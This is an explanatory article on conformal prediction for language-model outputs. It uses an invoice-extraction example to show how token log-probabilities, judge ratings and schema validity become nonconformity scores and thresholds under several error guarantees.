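# Nonconformity scores for language-model outputs: token log-probabilities, judge ratings and schema validity

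## What is a nonconformity score, and what does a conformal method do with it?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error guarantee to a predictive model's outputs. The user picks a tolerable error rate and supplies some past cases. The method returns a threshold, and the system holds back any output whose score lies beyond it. The guarantee holds for samples of any size and requires no assumptions about the model's inner workings or the shape of the data's distribution. It requires only a symmetry condition called exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information.

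Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the idea to earlier work on random sequences by Andrey Kolmogorov, who taught Vovk in Moscow. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, a very short computer program can pick out the 1 because nothing else in the row resembles it, whereas a program that picks out one particular zero has to specify its position. In Kolmogorov's theory, the 1 has a large "randomness deficiency" and each zero has a small one. The nonconformity score developed from this quantity.

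### The signals and the running example

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the surrounding software selects one. The probability of the whole output is the product of the selected tokens' probabilities. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, break down the probability of an agent's whole sequence of actions in the same way. Practitioners usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

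Three signals can feed a score for such an output:

- token log-probabilities ("logprobs"), the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced;
- a judge's rating, a grade from a language model with instructions to rate the output (the generating model itself or another one);
- schema validity, meaning whether the output parses and meets a formal specification of its fields, types and allowed values.

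Suppose a company uses a language model to extract the vendor, date and total from scanned invoices. The model returns a record for each invoice in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, and a record counts as wrong if any field differs from the invoice. The model gets 20% of records wrong, and the company can accept letting wrong records through on at most 5% of all invoices. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 200 records are wrong and at most 50 of them may pass, so the company has to withhold at least 150 wrong records. A clerk can handle the withheld records, but withholding correct ones wastes the clerk's time.

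### What the score is

A nonconformity score is a real number s(x, y) that a fixed rule assigns to an input x (the scanned page) and its output y (the JSON record). Larger values mean the output looks more suspicious. Signals that are higher for better outputs have to be reversed. For example, if a judge grades records from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, the score can be 10 minus the grade. For a log-probability, the score is its negative.

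Almost any quantity can serve as a nonconformity score. For an image classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. For a model that predicts a number, the standard choice is the distance between the prediction and the true value. Kaur and colleagues apply a conformal method to language-model agents on simulated household and science tasks. They build their score from an estimate of how well each step serves the task, which they get by sampling many continuations from that step and looking at how they end.

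Only the order of the scores matters. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that applying an increasing function to every score does not change their order, so a threshold on the log-probability of a record and a threshold on the probability itself flag the same records. A score therefore need not be a well-calibrated probability, or a probability at all.

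Most of the literature uses the score to build a prediction set. The method scores every possible answer for a new input and keeps those with low enough scores, so that the set contains the true answer with, for example, 95% probability. This works when the answers are a list of classes or a range of numbers. It is awkward for a JSON record, because nobody can list all possible records and the company wants only one. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant called outlier detection that fits better. It scores the one existing output and either passes it or flags it. Their demonstration screens online comments with a ready-made toxicity model, calibrated only on harmless comments.

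### From scores to a threshold

Practitioners most often use a version called split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced in 2002. For the invoice extractor, it works as follows.

1. Fix the scoring rule completely: the formula, the judge model, the judge's prompt.
2. Collect n held-out cases, the calibration set, and compute their scores. Here these are records that a person has checked against the invoice and found correct.
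3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error level α and take the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
5. Score each new record. Flag it if its score is above the threshold, and release it otherwise.

With 99 correct records and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four of the 99 calibration scores lie above it (if no two are equal). Suppose the threshold is 3.1. A new record with a score of 2.4 goes into the accounts, and one with a score of 3.8 goes to the clerk. The method guarantees that, on average, the system flags at most 5% of correct records.

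The guarantee depends on the n+1 in the formula. An engineer with 20 calibration cases might use the 19th smallest score as the threshold, since 19 is 95% of 20. A correct new record's score would then exceed the threshold with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. The proper rank is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, the largest of the scores, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or about 4.8%. The correction shrinks as the calibration set grows, and at n = 1,000 it hardly matters.

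### Why the threshold works

The proof assumes exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. If the company draws 100 invoices at random from a single archive without putting any back, the draws are dependent because each one changes what remains, yet they are still exchangeable. In the calibration above, the 99 correct records in the calibration set and a new correct record must be exchangeable with one another. That would be doubtful if the calibration set came from January and the new invoice came from a supplier who signed up in July. A later section covers the ways exchangeability can fail.

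We assume for now that the new correct record's score and the 99 calibration scores are all different. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest) among them. The system flags the record only if its score is above the 95th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100. The probability of flagging this correct record is therefore 5/100, or exactly 5%.

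In general, the probability that the new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Angelopoulos and Bates add that when the scores are continuous, the system releases a correct record with probability at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the false-alarm rate is at least α − 1/(n+1).

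Tied scores can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the system flags a record only when its score is strictly above the threshold. The guarantee therefore still holds, but ties can make the threshold useless. For example, suppose a record scores 0 if it passes schema validation and 1 if it fails. If at most four of the 99 correct records fail, the threshold, which is the 95th smallest score, is 0 and the system flags every failure. If five or more fail, the threshold is 1 and the system never flags anything, because no score can exceed 1. Angelopoulos and Bates mention a standard fix, which is to add a tiny amount of random noise to each score to break ties.

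The argument requires only that the same rule produced all 100 numbers, so the guarantee holds whatever the score means. If every record gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the 95th smallest of 99, the system flags 5% of correct records, as the guarantee requires, but it also flags only 5% of wrong ones. The guarantee also holds for a score that is highest for the records most likely to be right. Angelopoulos and Bates similarly note that prediction sets built from random scores still contain the truth as often as they should, but consist of a random sample of the possible answers.

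Their toxicity demonstration shows the difference between a valid score and a useful one. With α at 10%, the threshold flags 70% of toxic comments. That 70% depends on the toxicity model, and no theorem guarantees it. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) similarly explain that validity doesn't depend on how well a score separates anomalies from normal data, but the number of real anomalies the test can find does. For the invoice company, how well the score separates wrong records from correct ones determines how many correct records go to the clerk.

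The proof's one requirement of the score is that the calibration cases must not have shaped the scoring rule, which is easy to violate by accident. Suppose an engineer keeps rewriting the judge's prompt until the 99 calibration records all get good grades. Their nonconformity scores are now lower than those of fresh correct records, so the 100 scores are no longer exchangeable. The threshold comes out too low, and the system flags more than 5% of correct records. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a model overfits its training data and its errors there look smaller than its errors on new cases.

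Split conformal prediction gets its name from using one set of cases to build the score and another to calibrate it. An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model on all the data plus the new case, once for each possible answer. This makes better use of scarce data, but refitting a large language model for each candidate answer is infeasible.

### The same test as a p-value

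The comparison with a threshold has an equivalent form that conveys more than a yes or no. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

This is the conformal p-value. The 1 in the numerator counts the new record itself, since its score is equal to itself. If three of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new record's, then p = 4/100 = 0.04. If six are, p = 0.07. The system flags a record when p ≤ α, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this rule always agrees with the threshold rule. In the example, if the new score is above the 95th smallest calibration score, at most four calibration scores are at or above it, so p is at most 0.05 and the system flags the record. If the new score equals the 95th smallest, at least five are at or above it, so p is at least 0.06 and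 the record passes.

The p-value comes from a permutation test whose null hypothesis is that the new record is exchangeable with the correct ones. It is the proportion of random reshufflings of the cases that would put a score at least this large in the new record's position. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p is at most t is itself at most t for any level t, as Hennhöfer and colleagues state. Kaur and colleagues use a convenient approximation, describing such p-values as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. The distribution is not exactly uniform because p can take only 100 values with 99 calibration cases, and ties push it upward.

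A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the record has a 4% chance of being correct. The calculation used only correct records, so it does not account for how wrong records score. With the random-number score, a record with p = 0.04 has an 80% chance of being correct, the same as any other record from this extractor.

The formula also gives the smallest workable calibration set. Since p can never be lower than 1/(n+1), a rule that flags at p ≤ 0.05 needs n ≥ 19. With 18 cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so no record can be flagged. When using a threshold instead, the required rank is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the threshold is set to infinity by convention. The guarantee still holds trivially, because a system that flags nothing raises no false alarms. At α = 0.01, the minimum rises to 99 cases.

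### An average, not a promise about one record

The 5% is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over everything random in the procedure, including the new record and the draw of the calibration set. The rate for a particular kind of record, or for a particular calibration set, can therefore differ considerably from 5%.

If 95% of the correctly extracted invoices are printed, 5% are handwritten, and the score is always high for handwriting, the system might flag every correct handwritten record and no correct printed ones. Its overall false-alarm rate would be 5%, as the guarantee requires, but a supplier who writes invoices by hand would face a rate of 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the problem with two groups of people, one that always gets a correct prediction set and one that never does. A guarantee that held for every input separately would be better, but no method can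 provide one without further assumptions. Calibrating each known group on its own cases is a partial remedy, and a threshold can also be set to provide other guarantees.

The false-alarm rate can differ noticeably from 5%, depending on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. A company that calibrates once and uses the threshold for months keeps that threshold's rate until it recalibrates. Vovk showed that, for independent draws and continuous scores, the share of correct records that a fixed threshold releases follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 99 cases and α = 0.05, the parameters are 95 and 5. The false-alarm rate then has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and roughly nine calibration sets in ten give a rate between 2% and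 9%.

With the minimum of 19 cases, the spread is far wider. The threshold is the largest calibration score, and about one calibration set in seven gives a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation drops to about 0.7 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes; at α = 0.1, a set of that size typically keeps the share of covered cases between 88% and 92%. An invoice company would need someone to check records against invoices until they had found 1,000 correct ones, which would take about 1,250 records at the extractor's present error rate.

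Even a threshold that exactly matches its average behavior does not guarantee that the company's requirement is met. Calibration on correct records limits how many correct records the system flags, while the company's 5% tolerance applies to wrong records that get through. The two percentages are equal in this example only by coincidence. Out of 1,000 invoices with 800 correct records and 200 wrong ones, the threshold flags at most 40 of the correct records on average. If the score is a random number, the threshold also flags about 10 of the wrong records and lets 190 through, which is 19% of all invoices and far above the 5% the company can accept. Bounding that figure directly requires a calibration set that also contains wrong records.

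## What can the threshold be made to guarantee?

The threshold in the previous section was calibrated only on correct records, and it limited how many of them go to the clerk. If the company calibrates on different records or limits a different rate, the same scores can give a different threshold and a different guarantee.

### Calibrating on correct records or on wrong ones

Conformal anomaly detection calibrates the threshold on correct cases alone. It needs no examples of errors, which helps when errors are rare or hard to foresee, but it puts no limit on misses, meaning wrong records that the system releases.

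It also doesn't limit the share of the clerk's pile that is correct. Suppose a better extractor gets 10 of 1,000 records wrong. A 5% false-alarm rate sends about 50 correct records to the clerk, so even if the score catches all 10 errors, five-sixths of the pile is correct. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the conformal p-values of a batch of m records, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k records with the smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged records to α. In their demonstration on public space-shuttle data, they set the limit at 20%. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

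The company could instead calibrate on wrong records. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each class of cases separately, and "wrong" can be one of the classes. With 199 wrong records, the system releases a new record only if it scores below the 50th-lowest of them. A new wrong record passes with probability at most 50/200, or 25%. Since 20% of all records are wrong, the system releases wrong records for at most 5% of all invoices, which is the company's target. This depends on the base error rate staying at 20%. If it rises to 30%, the same threshold may release wrong records for 7.5% of invoices. The method also does not limit the share of correct records withheld.

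### Controlling the joint error rate

Conformal risk control limits the joint error rate directly, without using the base error rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method for any bounded loss that a stricter threshold never increases. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used it to decide when a language model should decline to answer.

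The calibration set is now a random sample of all records, right and wrong, with a person's verdict on each. Let λ be the threshold, so that the system withholds records scoring above λ and a lower λ is stricter. A record's loss is 1 if the system releases it and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise. L_n(λ) is the average loss over the n calibration records. The rule is to choose the least strict λ that satisfies

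(n/(n+1)) · L_n(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new record, which is the joint error rate, is then at most α. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues threshold a confidence score, so their λ runs in the opposite direction.)

The term 1/(n+1) counts the new record in advance as a released error. With 999 calibration records and α = 0.05, the condition allows 49 released errors, because (49 + 1)/1000 is exactly 5%. The threshold can therefore rise to just below the 50th-lowest score among the wrong records. With fewer than 19 calibration records, 1/(n+1) alone exceeds 5%, so the system has to withhold everything. A false-alarm threshold instead flags nothing on a set that small.

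To see why the rule works, suppose the company could also see whether the new record is correct. It could then choose the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 records is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new record is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at this threshold is at most α. The company sets the real threshold as if the new record had the largest possible loss, so the real threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold never releases an error that a looser one would withhold, so the expected loss at the real threshold is also at most α.

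That last step requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold must never increase the loss on any record. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the joint error qualifies because the threshold affects only whether the system answers, not the answer itself. An extractor that tries again whenever the system flags its first attempt would not qualify, because a stricter threshold could discard a correct first attempt and release a wrong second one. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum possible, whatever α the user chose.

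The loss can also be a fraction between 0 and 1. The company could count a released record with one wrong field out of three as a loss of 1/3, and the method would then limit the average share of wrong fields.

With continuous scores and independent records, the joint error rate also can't fall far below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least α − 2/(n+1), or 4.8% in the example. But the rule doesn't limit how many records the system withholds to meet the target. With a random score, the system meets the 5% target by releasing only a quarter of the records, and a fifth of those are wrong.

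### An average over calibration sets, or a bound for most of them

Like the false-alarm guarantee, conformal risk control limits an average over possible calibration sets. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of tumor pixels that an image model misses to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. In the invoice example with 999 records, nearly half of all calibration sets give a threshold whose true joint error rate is above 5%, usually by less than a percentage point.

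A company that calibrates once and then runs the system for a year may want more than that. The alternative is a guarantee that holds with high probability:

P(joint error rate of the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw. Markov's inequality extracts a statement of this kind from the average, but a weak one. With an average of 5%, it gives at most a 10% chance that the rate reaches 50%, which is no help with an extractor that is wrong only 20% of the time.

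A better approach is to replace the error rate measured on the calibration set with an upper confidence bound on the true rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues test several such bounds. For the invoice example with δ = 0.1, an exact binomial bound allows about 40 released errors among the 999 records, compared with 49 for the guarantee that holds on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder general-purpose bound, allows only 16. The safety margin in these methods shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the calibration set's size, which is slower than in conformal risk control, where it shrinks in inverse proportion to the size.

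### Controlling the error rate among answers

Someone who uses only the released records will care more about the share of them that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this the selective risk:

error rate among answers = P(released and wrong) / P(released).

The error rate among released records is not monotone in the threshold. If the system releases ten records and one is wrong, the error rate is 10%. A slightly stricter threshold might withhold one correct record, which raises the rate to one in nine, or about 11%. If an even stricter threshold also withholds the wrong record, the rate falls to zero.

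Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the requirement as a loss on each record. The loss is 1 for a released wrong record, 0 for a released correct record, and α for a withheld record. The expected loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among released records is at most α. Withholding a correct record raises its loss from 0 to α, which violates the monotonicity that the proof of conformal risk control requires.

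A general fix for non-monotone losses replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This fix is useless here. Every correct record then has a loss of α at every threshold, since some stricter threshold would withhold it, and every wrong record has a loss of at least α. The average loss therefore never drops below α, and the correction for the new record raises it above α, so the system withholds everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with one that makes only the average loss monotone. The second fix inflates the loss less, but its guarantee holds only asymptotically, in the limit of ever larger calibration sets.

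Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to choose a threshold. At each step they compute an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate among the released cases, then loosen the threshold if the bound is below the target and tighten it if not. With 5,000 cases the search visits 13 thresholds, so each bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/13, and all 13 hold together with probability at least 1−δ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set a target of at most 1% error with δ = 0.001. Their classifier answered 78.6% of the test cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. The search's weakness is that it assumes the error rate falls steadily as the threshold tightens. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that it may therefore end at a threshold that misses the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge in a footnote that with a badly skewed score the final bound, though still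 valid, can be far from the requested target.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the assumption by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis test:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, take as the null hypothesis that its error rate is above α, and compute a p-value from the calibration set.
3. Reject null hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below δ.
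4. Use any threshold whose null hypothesis was rejected, normally the least strict.

The simplest procedure for step 3 divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes each test harder to pass as the list grows. Another starts at a strict threshold and moves toward looser ones, testing each at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. The engineer has to choose the order before looking at the calibration data. Starting at the very strictest threshold would be a mistake, because too few records pass it for the test to succeed. Certifying a 5% error rate with 90% confidence takes at least 45 released calibration records, even if none of them is wrong (0.95^45 is just under 0.1).

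Angelopoulos's 2026 paper shows that conformal risk control still gives a guarantee on average for a non-monotone loss, up to an error term that depends on how much the result changes when one calibration case is added or removed. He tested this on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90% accuracy among answers. He estimated the error term at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data, but leaves a proof that this estimate is good enough to future work. Correcting for the error term raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test was much more conservative, as one would expect from a high-probability guarantee. The error term also depends on the score. If the error rate stays near α over a wide range of thresholds, adding or removing one case can move the chosen threshold a long way.

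A threshold can't always bring the error rate among released records down to a given target. If 20% of all records are wrong and the score is random, then on average 20% of released records are wrong at every threshold, so no threshold can guarantee 5%. The system can always meet a target for joint error, the share of all records that are both released and wrong, by withholding more records.

### Several candidates, or parts of one answer

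The rules so far apply to one finished output. When the possible answers form a short list, the system can build a prediction set and answer only if the set contains exactly one candidate. Suppose an invoice shows a net amount, a tax amount and a gross amount, and the model has to pick the total due. The system can score each candidate as one minus the model's probability for it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for multiple-choice questions. If the threshold is calibrated on the true amounts of past invoices, the set contains the true amount with probability at least 95%.

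*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied this to robots that use a language model to plan. The planner's options form a multiple-choice list, and the robot asks a person for help unless exactly one option passes the threshold.

This rule also limits the joint error rate. A lone candidate can be wrong only if the true answer is missing from the set, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the error rate among released answers can be higher. If 40% of invoices leave a single candidate and all the misses, 5% of invoices, are among them, 12.5% of the released totals are wrong. The rule can also be needlessly strict, since the 5% includes misses from sets of two or more, where a person decides anyway. If the true amount isn't on the list of candidates, no threshold can put it in the set.

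Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful sentence wastes the rest of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove individual claims instead. As Rubashevskii and colleagues describe the method, a model splits each response into short, separately checkable claims, and each claim gets a score. For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest score among the false claims. Any threshold below that score would have removed all of them. With 99 calibration responses and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of these scores, and the system keeps only claims that score below it. With probability at least 95%, every claim left in a new response is correct.

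The same method could be applied to an invoice record by treating each field as a claim. The system would leave a doubtful total blank and release the vendor and date. The 5% limit applies to whole responses, so up to one response in twenty may still contain one or more false claims. The guarantee doesn't limit how many true claims the system removes, and an empty response satisfies it.

The average can hide differences between topics here too. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold on responses about inventions and landmarks together. It met its target overall, but responses about inventions were free of false claims more often than required and those about landmarks less often. When they divided each score by a threshold predicted from the prompt, both categories came closer to the target, and the overall guarantee still held.

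### Calibrating without correctness labels

Checking records by hand takes a lot of work, and some recent methods are advertised as needing no labels. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calibrates on the model's outputs alone. It turns each response into a vector of length 1 and measures how well that vector lines up with those of the other responses in its batch. For a batch of n responses, the measure is the square root of the sum of squared cosines between the response's vector and all n vectors, including itself. It ranges from 1, for a response unrelated to the others, to √n, for one that points the same way as all of them. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the ratio of this measure to √n.

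The threshold guarantees that a new output, drawn like the calibration outputs, will score within it with probability at least 1−α. An output that scores within it is typical, but can still be wrong. For example, if the extractor always reads the net amount as the total, its repeated attempts agree perfectly and the score is low. A threshold calibrated at 5% on unlabeled records withholds about 50 of the invoice company's 1,000 records, so even with a perfect score, about 150 of the 200 wrong records get through. This kind of calibration can limit the clerk's workload, but not any error rate.

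The same paper contains a second method, conformal alignment, which does guarantee better quality. It sets one cutoff so that, with probability at least 1−α, a new batch passes a chosen test, such as whether filtering reduces the typical distance from reference answers. Setting the cutoff requires those reference answers for the calibration batches. A companion paper, *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), calls its version of conformal risk control "label-free" in the same sense, that ground truth is needed during calibration but not afterward, which is equally true of every labeled method in this section.

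### Errors in the labels

For free text, a program often labels an output as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The guarantee then covers the program's labels. Pang and colleagues use BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. A total with one wrong digit can score as very similar to the right one. Rubashevskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims.

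How often such verdicts are wrong depends heavily on the data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand for each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, counting how many words of the reference appeared in the response produced no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, where many answers are long, the same method produced 13 mistakes, and a related measure, F1, produced 45. They switched to asking a language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10 and required at least a 7, which reduced the mistakes to 4.

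They also show how to allow for these errors. The dangerous error is a false match, in which the program accepts a wrong answer. A false mismatch only makes the measured error rate too high. Raising the similarity cutoff never adds false matches, so conformal risk control can calibrate the cutoff. The true error rate is then, on average, at most the measured rate plus an allowance. With 4 false matches in 100 pairs, the allowance is (4 + 1)/101, or about 5 percentage points, and with none it is still about 1 point.

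If the invoice company used a matcher with a 5-point allowance, its 5% limit on released errors would really be a 10% limit. To keep the true limit at 5% with a 1-point allowance, it would have to calibrate for 4%. If the company calibrates on correct records only, wrong records mislabeled as correct tend to have high scores and push the threshold up. The system then catches fewer errors, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds because fewer correct records are flagged.

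The table lists the rules with the data each one needs.

| Rule | Calibration data | Quantity bounded | Quantity left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Correct outputs only | Share of correct outputs withheld | Share of wrong outputs released |
| Calibration on errors | Wrong outputs only | Share of wrong outputs released | Share of correct outputs withheld |
| Conformal risk control | Random sample of all outputs, labeled | Joint error rate, on average | Abstention rate; error rate among answers |
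| Learn then Test | Random sample of all outputs, labeled | Error rate among answers, with probability 1−δ | Abstention rate; possibly no threshold qualifies |
| Answer only if one candidate remains | Inputs with their true answers | Chance that the set misses the true answer, and so the joint error rate | How often one candidate remains; error rate among answers |
| Claim filtering | Responses with every claim labeled | Chance that any remaining claim is false | Number of true claims removed |
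| Calibration without labels | Unlabeled outputs | Share of all outputs withheld | Every error rate |

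## How does the quality of a score determine how often the system abstains?

Conformal risk control lets the company meet its 5% joint error rate with any score, even a random one. The score determines how many records the clerk has to check to meet that rate, and a short calculation gives the number.

### From the ROC curve to the abstention rate

Let π be the base error rate, the share of records that are wrong before the system withholds anything. At a given threshold, the system releases a share F of the wrong records and a share G of the correct ones. The joint error rate is then πF.

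If π is at most α, the system can release every record. If π is higher, the least strict threshold that meets the target has πF = α, so F = α/π. The system then releases a share α + (1−π)G of all records, and

abstention rate = 1 − α − (1−π)G.

For the invoice extractor, F = 0.05/0.20 = 25% for any score. The abstention rate is 0.95 − 0.8G, so the score affects it only through G, the share of correct records the system can release. If G is 70% at this threshold, the system abstains on 39% of invoices.

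G comes from the score's ROC curve, which plots the share of wrong records flagged against the share of correct records flagged at every threshold. The company needs only the point on the curve where the system flags 75% of wrong records. Most papers instead report the area under the whole curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random wrong record scores as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

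Calculating an abstention rate from an AUROC requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. A common assumption is that the scores of correct and wrong records are normally distributed with the same variance, and that the mean for wrong records is d standard deviations higher. Then AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and G = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(F)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.80 means d = 1.19. At F = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(F) = −0.67, so G = Φ(0.52), or about 70%.

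The table applies this to the invoice example. Its figures are calculated rather than measured, and their accuracy depends on how well the normal assumption holds.

| AUROC | Abstention at 5% joint error | Correct records sent to the clerk, per 1,000 invoices | Abstention at 5% error among answers | Wrong records caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (useless) | 75% | 600 | 100% | 5% |
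| 0.65 | 59% | 440 | 99% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 39% | 240 | 62% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 100 | 32% | 57% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 15% | 0 | 16% | 100% |

A 5% limit on the error rate among answers is much harder to meet with a mediocre score. When π is 20%, F can be at most 4/19 of G, so a wrong record must be almost five times less likely to pass than a correct one. With a useless score, both pass equally often, so the system never answers. At an AUROC of 0.65, it answers about 1% of the time.

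Calibrating on correct records alone fixes G at 95%, so a weak score causes the system to release more wrong records. With an AUROC of 0.80, the system sends only about 105 of 1,000 records to the clerk but releases 135 of the 200 wrong ones. A manager who looked only at the clerk's workload would think the system was working well.

### The best possible score

*Know When to Abstain*, a 2025 paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, treats the decision as a hypothesis test between "correct" and "wrong" and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). For each output, the test divides the probability of the observed evidence if the output is correct by the probability of the same evidence if the output is wrong. For any given number of answers, releasing the outputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest error rate among those answers.

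By Bayes' rule, the higher this ratio is, the lower the probability that the output is wrong. The best possible score is therefore the probability of error given everything the system can observe, or any increasing function of it. For example, if the system releases a record with a 30% chance of being wrong and withholds one with a 10% chance, swapping the two would let fewer errors through on average without changing the clerk's workload. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits this rule to Chow (1970) and later authors.

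Nobody knows the true ratio, so every practical score approximates it. Even the exact ratio might have an AUROC well below 1. If a smudge on a scanned invoice makes a 3 and an 8 look identical, each reading may have a 50% chance of being wrong, and no score computed from that scan can separate the right readings from the wrong ones. New evidence, such as the supplier's earlier invoices, might help separate them.

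Some abstention is unavoidable even with a perfect score. Kotte gives the minimum for a limit on the average loss among answers:

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α),

where μ is the average loss with no abstention and M is the largest loss a case can have. To see why, let p be the share of cases answered. Answered cases contribute at most αp to the overall average loss and withheld cases at most M(1−p), and the two together have to account for μ. For the invoice extractor, μ = 0.20 and M = 1, so the minimum is 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. (For joint error, it is simply π − α, or 15%.)

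Kotte divides the abstention that a given score needs into this floor and two gaps. The ordering gap comes from the score ranking cases imperfectly, and only a better score can shrink it. At an AUROC of 0.80 in the table, it is 62% minus 16%, or 46 percentage points. The dispersion gap appears only with fractional losses, such as the share of wrong fields in a record. If too few cases have the maximum loss, the system also has to withhold cases with smaller losses, and withholding each of those lowers the average loss by less.

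The minimum abstention rate can be high. On a standard task of finding names in news text, Kotte measured an average loss of 24% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 42% for one with 3 billion. With a 10% limit, the larger model must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs and the smaller one on at least 35.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into a search engine, five models had an average loss of 80%, which made the minimum abstention rate 78%. On a JSON extraction task, the average loss was 3.3%, so a 10% limit required no abstention. A company can therefore save work by measuring the base error rate before comparing scores.

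### Ranking and calibrated probabilities

Only the order of the scores matters, so a score can work well even if it is a poor estimate of the probability that an output is correct. Probabilities are called calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs given a 90% probability are correct. (This is a different sense of the word from calibrating a threshold.) If 80% of an extractor's records are correct, giving every record a probability of 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would be useless because it wouldn't distinguish correct records from wrong ones. A score that gave every correct record 99.9% and every wrong one 99.8% would separate them perfectly, even though the probabilities would be badly calibrated.

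Poor calibration misleads people who take confidence scores at face value. Kotte's models reported average confidences between 74% and 97% on tasks where their average loss ranged from 3% to 80%. A rule such as "answer if the confidence is above 90%" could fail badly on these tasks. A conformal threshold set on labeled cases corrects for this automatically.

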